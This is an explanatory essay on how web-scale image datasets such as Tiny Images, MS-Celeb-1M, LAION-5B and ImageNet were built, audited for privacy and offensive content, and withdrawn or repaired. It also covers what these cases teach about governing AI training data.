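# Audits and withdrawals of web-scale image datasets, and what they teach about governing AI training data

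## How these datasets are built, and what it means to withdraw one

A web-scale image dataset is a collection of millions or billions of pictures gathered automatically from the internet, too many for people to check one by one. Researchers and companies use these datasets to train computer vision systems, such as programs that recognise faces or draw pictures from written descriptions. Some of these systems are foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, calculated that looking at every picture in one such dataset, LAION-5B, for one second each would take 781 years of full-time work.

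Tiny Images (2008), MS-Celeb-1M (2016) and LAION-5B (2022) were each withdrawn or repaired after outsiders examined them. The three teams collected their pictures in different ways, which largely explains why the datasets had different faults. Tiny Images and MS-Celeb-1M distributed pictures, while LAION-5B distributed web addresses, and this affects how much a dataset's owner can take back.

### Searching by noun and by name

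To build the Tiny Images dataset, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman took all 75,062 non-abstract nouns from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings (*80 million tiny images*). Their program sent each noun to seven image search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista, and downloaded up to 3,000 pictures per word. It collected 97,245,098 pictures in eight months. After the team removed blank pictures and duplicates within each word's results, 79,302,017 remained.

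Torralba and colleagues labelled each picture with the noun they had used to search for it, and checked only a sample of these labels. They labelled 3,526 pictures by hand and found that, past the first hundred results for a word, only about 44% showed what the word named. They knew of methods for cleaning such data but judged them impractical for a dataset this large. To save space, they shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which people in their tests could still name the scene more than 80% of the time. The dataset fitted on one hard disk, and they put it online for download.

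Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2016) built *MS-Celeb-1M* from a list of people instead of nouns. They took real people from Freebase, a public database of facts, ranked them by how often they appeared on the web and kept the top million. They then collected about 100 pictures of each of the 100,000 highest-ranked people from popular search engines, some 10 million in all. They used the word "celebrity" loosely. More than 90% of the million appeared in fewer than 30 web documents, so the lower ranks of the 100,000 must have included people with very little public presence.

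Here too the search term served as the label. Guo and colleagues left mislabeled pictures in, partly because they could not check 10 million by hand and partly because neural networks tolerate some errors in their training data. They did check the much smaller set they used to test recognition. At least two of them judged each of its about 30,000 pictures, which took hundreds of hours. Checking the training set at that rate would have taken more than 300 times as long. They released a thumbnail of each picture and the face cropped from it.

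### Extracting picture links from a crawl of the web

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German non-profit, built its datasets without using a search engine. It wanted an open equivalent of the data behind CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits a picture. OpenAI published CLIP but never the 400 million picture-text pairs it was trained on. LAION's datasets have since become the most common substitute for those pairs, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

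Buschek and Thorp reproduce one example from such a dataset, a photograph paired with the words "Garden center worker selling potted flower". Its path into the dataset begins with Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying pages from the public web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. Recent snapshots hold around 3 billion pages each. In the code of the garden centre page, an IMG tag gives the photograph's address and its alt text, a written description of the picture. Screen readers read alt text aloud for people who cannot see the picture, and search engines index it.

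LAION's program finds the image tags in Common Crawl's files and copies each image's address and alt text. It drops images without alt text, which excludes most images on the web, since Buschek and Thorp put the share with alt text at under 40%. Much of the remaining alt text is sales copy. Sellers on the shopping platform Shopify often write alt text to rise in search results, and SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, seems to fill it in automatically from the slides.

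Next a worker machine downloads the photograph. The program discards pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. CLIP then converts the photograph into a list of numbers, *u*, and the alt text into another list of the same length, *v*. As *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains, the filter compares the two by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

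This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It can range from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a better match. In practice even good matches score low. Only 22,645 pairs in all of LAION-5B score above 0.5.

Suppose the garden centre pair scores 0.285. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped every pair below 0.3, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples, so this pair would have been left out of the smaller dataset. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) set the threshold for the larger dataset at 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else, so the pair would have been kept. That filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify.

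Buschek and Thorp found that raising LAION's thresholds by 0.01 would have removed 937,489,831 pairs, about 16% of the dataset, including the one with the garden centre worker. The CLIP score measures only how well the text fits the picture, so a scanned passport with the alt text "passport" should score well. LAION also used CLIP to try to filter out illegal content, but it left offensive material in and tagged it so that users could decide what to exclude.

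What LAION publishes about the photograph is one row of a table. The values below, apart from the text, are invented.

| Column | Value for the example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | a 64-bit integer |
| URL | address of the photograph on the original website |
| Text | Garden center worker selling potted flower |
| Height and width | 683 and 1,024 pixels |
| Similarity | 0.285 |
| "Not safe for work" score, 0 to 1 | 0.01 |
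| Watermark score, 0 to 1 | 0.80 |

The row doesn't contain the photograph, which LAION downloaded to compute the scores and then discarded. To train a model, a researcher runs img2dataset, a free tool that downloads the pictures again from their addresses. One machine can download 100 million pictures in 20 hours, and ten machines can download all of LAION-5B in a week. The pair becomes a training example only after this second download. A CLIP-type model learns to represent the photograph with numbers close to those for its alt text and far from those for other texts. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns to produce pictures from texts like this alt text.

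### How a link table differs from a set of pictures

A dataset in this form is a link table, which lists web addresses with captions and metadata. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes the organisation's datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". That description is accurate but incomplete, and distributing links rather than pictures has considerable practical consequences.

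Some of the links in these datasets stop working over time. In 2023 about 10% of LAION-5B's links no longer worked, according to *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023). Later figures come from DataComp, a project that in 2023 released CommonPool, a larger table of 12.8 billion image-text pairs collected in much the same way. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tried a random 12.8 million CommonPool links in April 2025, and 21.4% failed. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) had tried 372 million DataComp links by 3 April 2026 and failed to download 23.9%. The teams used different samples and settings, so these figures are not a clean measure of decay. A failed download also doesn't always mean that the picture is gone.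 In the 2026 crawl, servers refused access about as often as they reported a missing file.

Two teams that download the images in the same table a year apart therefore train on different pictures. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports training models on under 90% of the images in DataComp's table and coming close to DataComp's published results, but not matching them. Auditors, too, can inspect only the pictures that are still available, while earlier users may still have the rest. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes testing links and drawing again until 10,000 worked, which is a reasonable way to get a sample but leaves out the images that have disappeared.

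A link can also keep working while the picture behind it changes. Whoever controls the address can put a different file there, by accident or to feed bad examples to future models. LAION guarded against this in early 2023 by computing a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes. This protects users only if they compare hashes after downloading and discard any picture whose hash doesn't match.

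LAION does not host the pictures and, as Schuhmann and colleagues state in the LAION-5B paper, owns no copyright in them. Its licence covers only the table and allows commercial use, although the paper advises using the dataset only for academic research. Someone who finds a private photograph through the table can ask LAION to delete the row or ask the website to delete the file. The paper says that deleting the file at the source automatically removes the picture from LAION-5B, but this does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

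There are many of those earlier users, and each made a new copy. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote, people had downloaded DataComp's datasets 2.2 million times from Hugging Face, the platform that hosts them, though not everyone who downloads a table goes on to download the pictures. When someone does, the websites that host the pictures pay for the traffic. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) points out that these websites often belong to public institutions, and presents a dataset whose maintainers store the pictures themselves and can substitute a similar one when a picture has to be removed. They can do this because they chose pictures they understood to be in the public domain, an option that LAION did not have for most of the web.

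### From the person pictured to the trained model

Hong and colleagues trace personal information from a website to a web archive, a link table, a downloaded dataset and finally a model. The table below lists these steps, plus a separate one we added for derivatives, and shows what the party in control at each step can still undo.

| Where the picture is | Who controls it | What they can undo | What remains |
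|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Uploader and site host | Delete the picture; block crawlers | Copies on other sites and all earlier downloads |
| Crawl | Common Crawl | Leave the site out of future snapshots | Tables built from older snapshots |
| Link table or picture set | Dataset owner | Delete entries, stop distribution, issue a corrected version | Copies that users already hold |
| Local copy | Each user | Delete it or clean it | Whatever the user has made from it or passed on |
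| Derivative | Its maker | Delete it, or apply the owner's corrections | Copies of the derivative, and models trained on it |
| Trained model | Its developer | Retrain it or stop offering it | Copies of the model, if the developer released it |

The middle column leaves out the people in the pictures, unless they uploaded the pictures themselves. LAION did not notify anyone. In its datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins, LAION treats a website's robots.txt file, where the site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone, as consent. It concedes there that people in a photograph may never have agreed to its upload. The file is of limited use even to site owners. Common Crawl obeys it, but LAION built LAION-400M from pages crawled between 2014 and 2021, and many sites added restrictions against AI crawlers only from 2023. The tool that downloads CommonPool's pictures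 does not check the current file, although it obeys tags on individual images.

An audit is a systematic examination of what a dataset contains, usually by people who did not build it. If auditors find a serious problem, the owner has two main options. The owner can withdraw the dataset, which means removing it from official distribution, with or without giving a reason. Some authors call this retraction. The owner can also repair the dataset by deleting entries, replacing labels or blurring faces, and either keep it available or bring it back. Both options directly affect only the third row of the table. A user's copy of a picture set like Tiny Images or MS-Celeb-1M is complete and remains usable whatever the owner does. A copy of a withdrawn link table also remains usable for as long as its links work.

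A derivative is a dataset or model made from another dataset, such as a cleaned copy, a subset, a set of new labels or a trained network. LAION made some itself, including a subset of 170 million high-resolution pictures and another of 120 million that a program had rated as attractive. Stable Diffusion's developers trained on subsets of this kind. Derivatives can also be made from other derivatives. In 2026, Oh and colleagues released machine-written captions for about 490 million pictures from nine collections, including roughly 107 million from LAION's aesthetic subsets. Their release contains only text, so a search for copies of the original images would miss it.

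A dataset's owner can reach some copies and derivatives indirectly. LAION (2024) reports that when it withdrew LAION-5B, it also took down the derivatives it knew of and urged users to delete their copies. With the repaired version, it offered users a way to clean the data they still held by comparing the old table with the new one and deleting every entry that had been removed. This works only if users choose to do it and if derivatives still record which LAION entry each item came from. A trained model keeps no such record, and deleting the entries does not change it, though its developer can clean the data and train again.

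## Tracing where faces came from: MS-Celeb-1M and other face datasets

Adam Harvey, an American artist and researcher living in Berlin, began investigating face datasets in 2010 and had collected more than 300 of them by early 2019. That February he texted a friend, Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to ask whether she knew that her face was in one. Murgia (2019), in the Financial Times feature *Who's using your face*, reports that York did not know, and that when she looked she found nearly a dozen pictures of herself from between 2008 and 2015, including photographs from closed meetings and stills from videos of her talks. The dataset, IJB-C, covers 3,500 people. A contractor compiled it for Iarpa, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services.

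The feature appeared on 19 April 2019, the same week Harvey launched MegaPixels, a website he built with the technologist Jules LaPlace to document face datasets and the papers that cite them. By 6 June, the owners had taken three of the documented datasets offline: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, Duke University's DukeMTMC and Stanford University's Brainwash.

### How Harvey traced a dataset

Harvey traced the source of each dataset's pictures and the people who used the dataset. To find the source, he could often rely on identifiers in the files. MS-Celeb-1M gives each person a code, such as m.06y3r for Steve Jobs, which anyone can look up in Google's Knowledge Graph to get a name and a short description. Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, searched the Wikipedia descriptions of the people in the dataset for the word "journalist" and found 798 people with 69,219 pictures between them.

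Pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr also have identifiers. In *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data*, a study for the Munich Security Conference, Harvey matched these identifiers against embassies' accounts and found 8,428 embassy photographs in three datasets. He also counted the pictures in 30 public face datasets by source. The datasets held some 24 million pictures of about a million people. More than 15 million of the pictures came from search engines, 5.8 million from Flickr, 2.5 million from the film database IMDb and nearly 500,000 from surveillance cameras.

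To find out who had used a dataset, Harvey took the list of papers citing it from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. He then checked whether each paper had used the data and mapped the papers by their authors' institutions. The check matters because many papers cite a dataset without using it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, read a sample of 276 papers citing MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and found that 179 had used them. For DukeMTMC, the figure was 114 of 275.

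Neither the files nor the papers record whether the people pictured had consented, so Harvey and the Financial Times asked some of them. Besides York, the newspaper identified an Al Jazeera journalist and at least three Middle Eastern political activists in IJB-C, none of whom had known they were in it. The photographs had Creative Commons licences, which photographers use to let others copy their pictures, and the dataset's makers had treated that as sufficient.

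### Who was in MS-Celeb-1M

Microsoft released the full list of one million names along with its 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, and left researchers to find pictures of the other 900,000 themselves. Guo and colleagues told them that the supplied pictures covered only about 75% of the people in the test set, and encouraged anyone who wanted to do better to bring in outside data. At least one group did so. Harvey describes a paper in which researchers at a joint laboratory of SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the names as search queries and added about 7 million pictures of 285,000 more people.

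Guo and colleagues chose celebrities because pictures of well-known people could go into a public dataset, whereas a security department, they wrote, may hold many labelled faces but cannot share them. But they ranked people by web mentions, which brought in many who were hardly famous. To show this, Harvey published 24 names from the list, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, the filmmaker Laura Poitras, the artist Ai Weiwei and Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* criticises the trade in personal data.

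The press blurred the difference between people whose pictures Microsoft distributed and people it only named. *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* (Murgia, 2019) counts Zuboff, the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen, and the former US trade commissioner Julie Brill among the people in the dataset. According to Harvey's list, Microsoft distributed only their names. It distributed pictures for eight of his 24 examples, including 107 of Schneier, 104 of Poitras and 220 of Ai. Harvey thinks it more likely than not that other groups then collected pictures of the remaining 16. That is a reasonable guess, since Microsoft had invited them to, but he doesn't document it person by person.

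These examples are also weak evidence of how many private people the dataset contained. Harvey notes that most of the people in it were American and British actors, and the 798 journalists make up less than 1% of the total. He looked for journalists and critics of surveillance, and the ones he found show that Microsoft included people who had never agreed to it and some who would have objected strongly. One was the technology writer Adam Greenfield, who told the Financial Times that he was "in no sense a public person". Estimating how many others felt the same way would have required contacting a random sample of the 100,000, which neither Harvey nor the newspaper attempted.

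### Who used it

Microsoft's website offered the dataset for non-commercial research only, but among the papers that cited it, Harvey and Murgia found work by researchers at IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, and the Chinese face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. Microsoft itself had weakened the restriction by running public competitions on the data. OrionStar, a Beijing company, won in 2017 and advertised its result in a press release. A corporate author on a paper does not prove that the company broke the licence, because a company's researchers can publish work that never becomes a product.

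The evidence for the military connection is similar. On 10 April 2019 the Financial Times reported, in an article The Irish Times carried as *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI*, that researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab had written three papers with researchers from the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission controls. One of the papers describes a way to reconstruct a person's surroundings from the light on their face. Pedro Domingos, a professor at the University of Washington, said an intelligence agency could use this to learn where someone in a photograph had been. The article does not mention MS-Celeb-1M, but Harvey found that the researchers had used its pictures. Microsoft replied that the research complied with US and local laws and that it had published the work so everyone could benefit.

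SenseTime and Megvii also supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have tracked and interned Uighurs and other Muslims. This link to Xinjiang was the most serious charge in the coverage, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Citations show that both companies worked with the faces, and separate reporting shows that both sold to the Xinjiang authorities. Neither Harvey nor the Financial Times traced a system in use in Xinjiang to a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which would be hard to do from outside the companies. The dataset may well have helped the companies improve their products, but they could also collect faces of their own, as SenseTime's partners in Hong Kong had done.

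Some researchers defended sharing face datasets, telling Murgia that without public ones, only companies such as Facebook and Google, which hold billions of their users' photographs, could build the best face recognition. Karl Ricanek of the University of North Carolina Wilmington, who had built two public face datasets, said he worried about those companies, not the government. His argument supports having public datasets of some kind, but it doesn't explain why their makers could not ask the people pictured for permission.

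### Cameras on a campus and in a café

Unlike the makers of MS-Celeb-1M, who never had any contact with the people in their dataset, the makers of DukeMTMC filmed their subjects themselves. On one day in March 2014, a team at Duke University in North Carolina, working with colleagues in Modena, Italy, recorded about 2,000 people with eight cameras. They timed the recording to catch students walking between classes, and each camera ran for 85 minutes. The team wanted to improve methods for following a person from one camera to the next. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the work.

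Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, described the consent arrangements in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle. His team had put up posters at every entrance to the recording area, with an email address and phone number so that people could ask to have their data erased, and nobody did. The posters gave people more notice than anyone in MS-Celeb-1M received, but they are weak evidence of consent. It's unclear how many people read them, and those who did could not have known that the recordings would go on a public website.

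The recordings then spread widely. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reports that MegaPixels verified 143 citations from China, nearly half of the world total, and 57 from the United States. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) lists users including two Chinese military universities, SenseTime, Megvii, the camera maker Hikvision, the US Department of Homeland Security, IBM and Microsoft. Harvey remarks that Chinese companies used the data for the same technical reasons as everyone else.

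Tomasi wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had no interest in establishing who people were. His project tracked movement, which is consistent with the first claim. But in 2017 the dataset's creators presented a follow-up paper as useful for "surveillance and security applications". Other researchers cropped the recordings into a dataset for re-identification, which means finding the same pedestrian in different cameras' footage. Some of the images ended up in a face recognition dataset called QMUL-SurvFace.

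Brainwash, a smaller dataset, holds 11,917 images from three days in late 2014 at the Brainwash Cafe in San Francisco, whose owners streamed a webcam to the internet. Researchers at Stanford saved the images and marked 81,973 heads in them to train a program that detects people in crowds. *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (The Stanford Daily, 2020) reports that the program could not recognise anyone and that most of the faces are blurry. The paper on the dataset does not mention any notice to customers. *Brainwash Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) identifies two papers from the National University of Defense Technology that used the images, and one linked to Megvii.

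After Harvey publicised the two military papers, Semantic Scholar stopped showing their links to Brainwash. He calls this censorship, but he shows only that the links disappeared, not who removed them or why. His method is vulnerable to such changes because it depends on an index that someone else maintains.

A fourth dataset from the same period, UnConstrained College Students, had the most clearly covert origin. Between February 2012 and September 2013, Terry Boult, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs, photographed about 1,700 students with a long-range surveillance camera without telling them. He wanted natural pictures of people looking down at their phones or wearing scarves. Boult told Murgia that state law didn't require the students' permission as long as he didn't know who they were.

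He also made users apply for access, and his records show that at least four private companies had downloaded the dataset. None of them seems to have published anything with it, so a search of the literature would not have found them.

### Photographs from Flickr

MegaFace is a larger example of the same problem. Researchers at the University of Washington built it from a Yahoo collection of 100 million Flickr photographs and videos with Creative Commons licences. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace Dataset*, counts 4.75 million faces in 3.3 million photographs by 48,383 Flickr users. He read the licence of every photograph and found that 69% prohibited commercial use. Every licence required users to credit the photographer in some way, but MegaFace supplied no credits.

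For this dataset, download requests were a better record of users than published papers. The university had required people to submit a request, and Kashmir Hill, a reporter at the New York Times, obtained the thousands of requests under public records law. Harvey found Europol and the Turkish police among the requesters, as well as Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces. The requests show who wanted the data but don't prove that they used it. Police forces rarely publish computer vision papers, so citation counts for face datasets probably understate police use and overstate universities' share.

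IBM took about a million faces from the same Yahoo collection for Diversity in Faces, which it released in January 2019 to make face recognition fairer. Existing datasets contained mostly men and mostly people with light skin. IBM began its announcement, quoted in Raicu's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, by asking readers whether anyone had ever treated them unfairly. In March, NBC News reported that neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had given permission (Biometric Update, *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*). IBM said it was committed to protecting privacy. A photographer in Illinois later sued. Harvey (2021) reports in *IBM Diversity in Faces* that "party", "family" and "wedding" were among the ten most common tags on the photographs he examined.

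IBM had downloaded only pictures with Creative Commons licences, so the photographers had in a sense agreed to copying, but the people in the pictures had not. Ryan Merkley, then the head of Creative Commons, said in a statement quoted in The Irish Times' edition of *Who's using your face* that the licences deal with copyright, which "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". A fairness dataset makes this problem worse because its makers need more faces from the groups that earlier datasets left out.

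In early 2021 Harvey and Liz O'Sullivan, the technology director of a New York privacy group, opened a search tool for Flickr users on Exposing.ai, the successor to MegaPixels. It covers more than 3 million images, according to *Here's a Way to Learn if Facial Recognition Systems Used Your Photos* (Price, 2021). A user enters an account name or a photograph's address, and the tool looks for an exact match in the datasets' records, according to the site's *FAQ* (Harvey, 2021). The tool protects the searcher's privacy by not analysing faces, but people who appear in someone else's photographs therefore have to know whose account to look under.

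### How the owners responded

Five of these datasets came down, and the owners gave five different accounts of why.

| Dataset | What the owner did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Closed the website in spring 2019 | The research challenge was over; the employee who ran the site had left |
| DukeMTMC | Closed the website on 25 April 2019 | The study had broken the terms of its ethics approval |
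| Brainwash | Removed the files by 2 June 2019 | The person who deposited the data had asked |
| UnConstrained College Students | Took the data down temporarily in 2019 | Press coverage had exposed some of its metadata |
| MegaFace | Stopped distribution in June 2020 | The challenge was over and the platform was too much work to maintain |

Microsoft did not announce that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M, so the date is uncertain. Peng and colleagues put the removal in April 2019. Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, also reports that the dataset was available until April. Harvey's page gives May in one place and April in another. Most people learned of the removal only on 6 June, when Murgia reported it in the Financial Times.

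In that report, Microsoft said that the site "was intended for academic purposes" and that a former employee had run it. It also said it had retired the site because the research challenge had ended. Neither explanation mentioned consent or any of the uses that Harvey had found. Peng and colleagues nevertheless treat the removal as a response to the criticism, since it came within days of a critical report and the end of a challenge is not commonly a reason in itself to delete a dataset. The timing makes their reading more likely than Microsoft's. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher then at the Alan Turing Institute in London, guessed that Microsoft's lawyers had worried about European data protection law, which restricts the use of faces to identify people. Microsoft said it was not aware of any implications under that law.

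The University of Washington also said little about MegaFace. In 2019, a spokesperson told the New York Times that the researchers had moved on to other projects and had no time to comment, Business Insider reported.

Duke did not answer the Financial Times either, but it gave its student newspaper a fuller explanation. After the press reports, the university's institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects, looked into the study. The board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space", with the data available only on request, but Tomasi's team had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Tomasi accepted this in his letter, writing that he had believed he was following the board's guidance but had failed to consult it at critical points. He apologised to everyone recorded. Peng and colleagues note that the apology never appeared in an official channel,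 so a researcher looking for the dataset would have found a dead link and no explanation.

Duke could name a specific fault because its board had set conditions that the study broke. Under Stanford's rules, the university had no comparable violation to admit. A spokesperson told The Stanford Daily that the researchers had not installed or operated the café's webcam, and that the university's board does not require consent for existing images that are already public. Stanford also said that it doesn't track the use of research materials after release. Most web-scale datasets consist entirely of existing public images, so a board applying Stanford's rule would have had no reason to ask for consent for MS-Celeb-1M or MegaFace.

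Michael Schoenfeld, Duke's vice president for public affairs, said of the people who had downloaded DukeMTMC, "We have no way of knowing how it was used". Neither Duke nor Microsoft clearly told those who still had copies to stop using them, and many researchers continued.

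## Inspecting labels, captions and pictures: Tiny Images, ImageNet and LAION-400M

Harvey had to match identifiers and read papers to learn where faces came from and who used them. In June 2020 Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at the privacy start-up UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, found a serious fault in Tiny Images by reading its labels. *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) reported that the dataset's categories included racial slurs and sexual insults. By then the dataset had been public for twelve years, and researchers had cited it more than 1,700 times. According to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), nobody had audited it before.

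### How slurs became labels

The slurs came from WordNet, which psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling in 1985. Like any large dictionary, it includes insults. Torralba and colleagues had used its nouns as search terms and as labels. Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, so a search for a slur returned pictures that somebody on the web had probably described with it. The team's program then stored the slur as the picture's label, without anyone having to read it.

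Prabhu and Birhane call this inheritance the "WordNet effect", and they also found it in Tencent ML-Images, a dataset of 18 million pictures. That dataset still had at least 315 categories for people that the makers of ImageNet, which is also based on WordNet, had judged unsuitable. These included "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

Prabhu and Birhane showed the number of pictures under the worst labels in a bar chart, from which reporters read slightly different counts. Gizmodo reported more than 1,750 pictures under the N-word, while VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* gives nearly 2,000. Gizmodo also reported thousands of pictures under labels such as "child molester" and "rape suspect" and under crude words for female genitalia. Many of the pictures were ordinary. The Register, the news site that alerted MIT, described pictures of Black people under the N-word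 and of women holding their children under "whore", as quoted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020).

The average noun in Tiny Images had about 1,060 pictures, so the N-word category was larger than most. But even 2,000 pictures are only 0.0025% of the dataset. Torralba's team labelled 3,526 pictures by hand. A random sample of that size would have had less than a one in ten chance of including any picture from that category, while a search of the list of nouns would have found the category in seconds.

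### A census of ImageNet's pictures

Most of Prabhu and Birhane's audit was about ImageNet, which holds 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and their colleagues built it in 2009 from WordNet nouns and search engines, much as Torralba's team had, but they also paid more than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check over 160 million candidate pictures. Most researchers use only the part of ImageNet chosen for a yearly competition, about 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A neural network's success in the 2012 competition helped start the deep learning boom.

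Nearly all of those 1,000 categories are animals and objects, so reading the labels would have turned up little. The auditors had to find offensive pictures under harmless words, and there were more than a million pictures, too many to look through themselves, so they used models to decide where to look. Face analysis models estimated the number, age and gender of the people in each picture. Another model gave each picture a probability of being a neutral photograph, a drawing or one of three kinds of sexual image. Prabhu and Birhane added up the three sexual probabilities for each picture and averaged the totals within each category. Five categories stood out: bikinis (0.86), two kinds of one-piece swimsuit (0.80 and 0.77), miniskirts (0.62) and brassieres (0.61).

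This left about 7,000 pictures. Five volunteers searched all of them for pictures taken up women's skirts, voyeuristic beach photographs, exposed genitals and pornography, and the auditors listed only those on which all five agreed. The list had 61 pictures, including 24 voyeuristic beach photographs from the bikini category.

Sixty-one is a minimum, because a category with a few bad pictures among many harmless ones has a low average and the volunteers would never have seen it. The count also excludes every picture on which the volunteers disagreed, and some cases depend on context. One picture under "kimono" showed exposed genitals but turned out to be an art photograph by Nobuyoshi Araki. The auditors note that merely having a copy would be an offence in some countries.

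Even a small number of pictures can do a lot of harm to the people in them. Prabhu and Birhane ran pictures from these categories through a face search engine and easily identified some of the women, who included teachers, medical professionals and professors. They reported this to the dataset's curators but did not publish how many women they identified or where the pictures were, for fear of drawing attention to them.

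### Could Tiny Images have been cleaned?

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman responded on 29 June 2020, within days of hearing about the audit. Unlike Microsoft, they said plainly what was wrong. In the statement quoted by The Next Web, they apologised for the derogatory categories and offensive images, and blamed an automated procedure that relied on WordNet. They withdrew the dataset permanently and asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies. VentureBeat also quoted them as saying that such material "alienates an important part of our community".

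The auditors had recommended deleting only the offensive categories. According to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*, Torralba also spoke of taking the dataset down to remove the offensive content. The formal statement ruled out a repair on the grounds that the dataset was too large and that people would have trouble recognising what was in its 32 by 32 pixel images. Checking by hand, even if feasible, "will not guarantee that offensive images can be completely removed".

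This argument fails for the labels. There were about 75,000 of them, so a person who spent five seconds on each would finish in just over 100 hours. WordNet arranges its nouns in a hierarchy, so a reviewer could have started with the words for people. Deleting a category whose label is a slur also removes every picture under it, without anyone having to look at them.

Offensive pictures under harmless nouns are a harder problem. Looking at all 79 million pictures for one second each would take one person about eleven years of full-time work. ImageNet's workers had looked at twice as many, so this was possible with enough money. The small size of the pictures is a stronger objection to checking them by eye. Torralba and colleagues had found that people could name the scene in such a picture more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer that accurate would still miss a lot. Recognising a beach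 is also easier than seeing that a woman on it does not know she is being photographed.

No web-scale dataset could meet the standard of complete removal. Biderman and Scheirer (2020) suggest a lower standard in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*. They borrow smoke testing from software engineering, where programmers run a few quick checks for obvious failures. For a dataset, these would be searches for hate speech, profanity and pornography. As people reported further problems, the owner would release revised versions and document what was removed and why.

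Software can speed up such checks, though some of its selections are odd. In *Inferring Offensiveness In Images From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), researchers used CLIP to pick out possibly offensive pictures in ImageNet. It flagged 40,501, and the largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. It also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. The researchers treated the result as documentation and advised against using it to delete particular images.

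The owners could therefore have repaired the labels within weeks, but could have fixed the pictures only in part. Their decision is easier to defend than the reason they gave for it. By their own estimate, 23% of the pictures, about 18 million, showed people, and nobody had asked those people for permission. Deleting slurs would not have changed that. But a list of categories to delete would have helped the many researchers who kept their copies or used derivatives such as CIFAR-10, a small dataset drawn from Tiny Images that remained in use.

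### How ImageNet's owners reviewed its labels

ImageNet's owners chose to repair their dataset. Its best-known critics, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, objected to the offensive labels it attached to real people in their essay *Excavating AI*, published in September 2019. As Prabhu and Birhane summarise the essay, they also objected to labelling people by their appearance at all, because it revives physiognomy, the discredited idea that a person's character shows in the face. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) lists "pipe smoker", "alcoholic" and "rape suspect" among the labels, and a photograph can show the first of these but not the last.

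Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), whose team included Deng and Li, began the ImageNet review described in *Towards Fairer Datasets* in September 2018. They disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted their paper in August. They announced the work on ImageNet's website on 17 September, the same month as Crawford and Paglen's essay, and stressed that they had "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" it on their own. Gizmodo reported that ImageNet removed 600,000 pictures after ImageNet Roulette, an art project, had exposed the bias in its labels. The critics may have hastened the announcement, but they did not start the review that led to the removal.

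ImageNet's builders had tried to keep slurs out in 2009 by dropping every category whose WordNet definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This failed because WordNet does not mark all insults, and some categories with harmless names list offensive synonyms. For the new review, twelve graduate students read all 2,832 categories for people. They flagged a category as unsafe if it was offensive in itself or could offend when misapplied.

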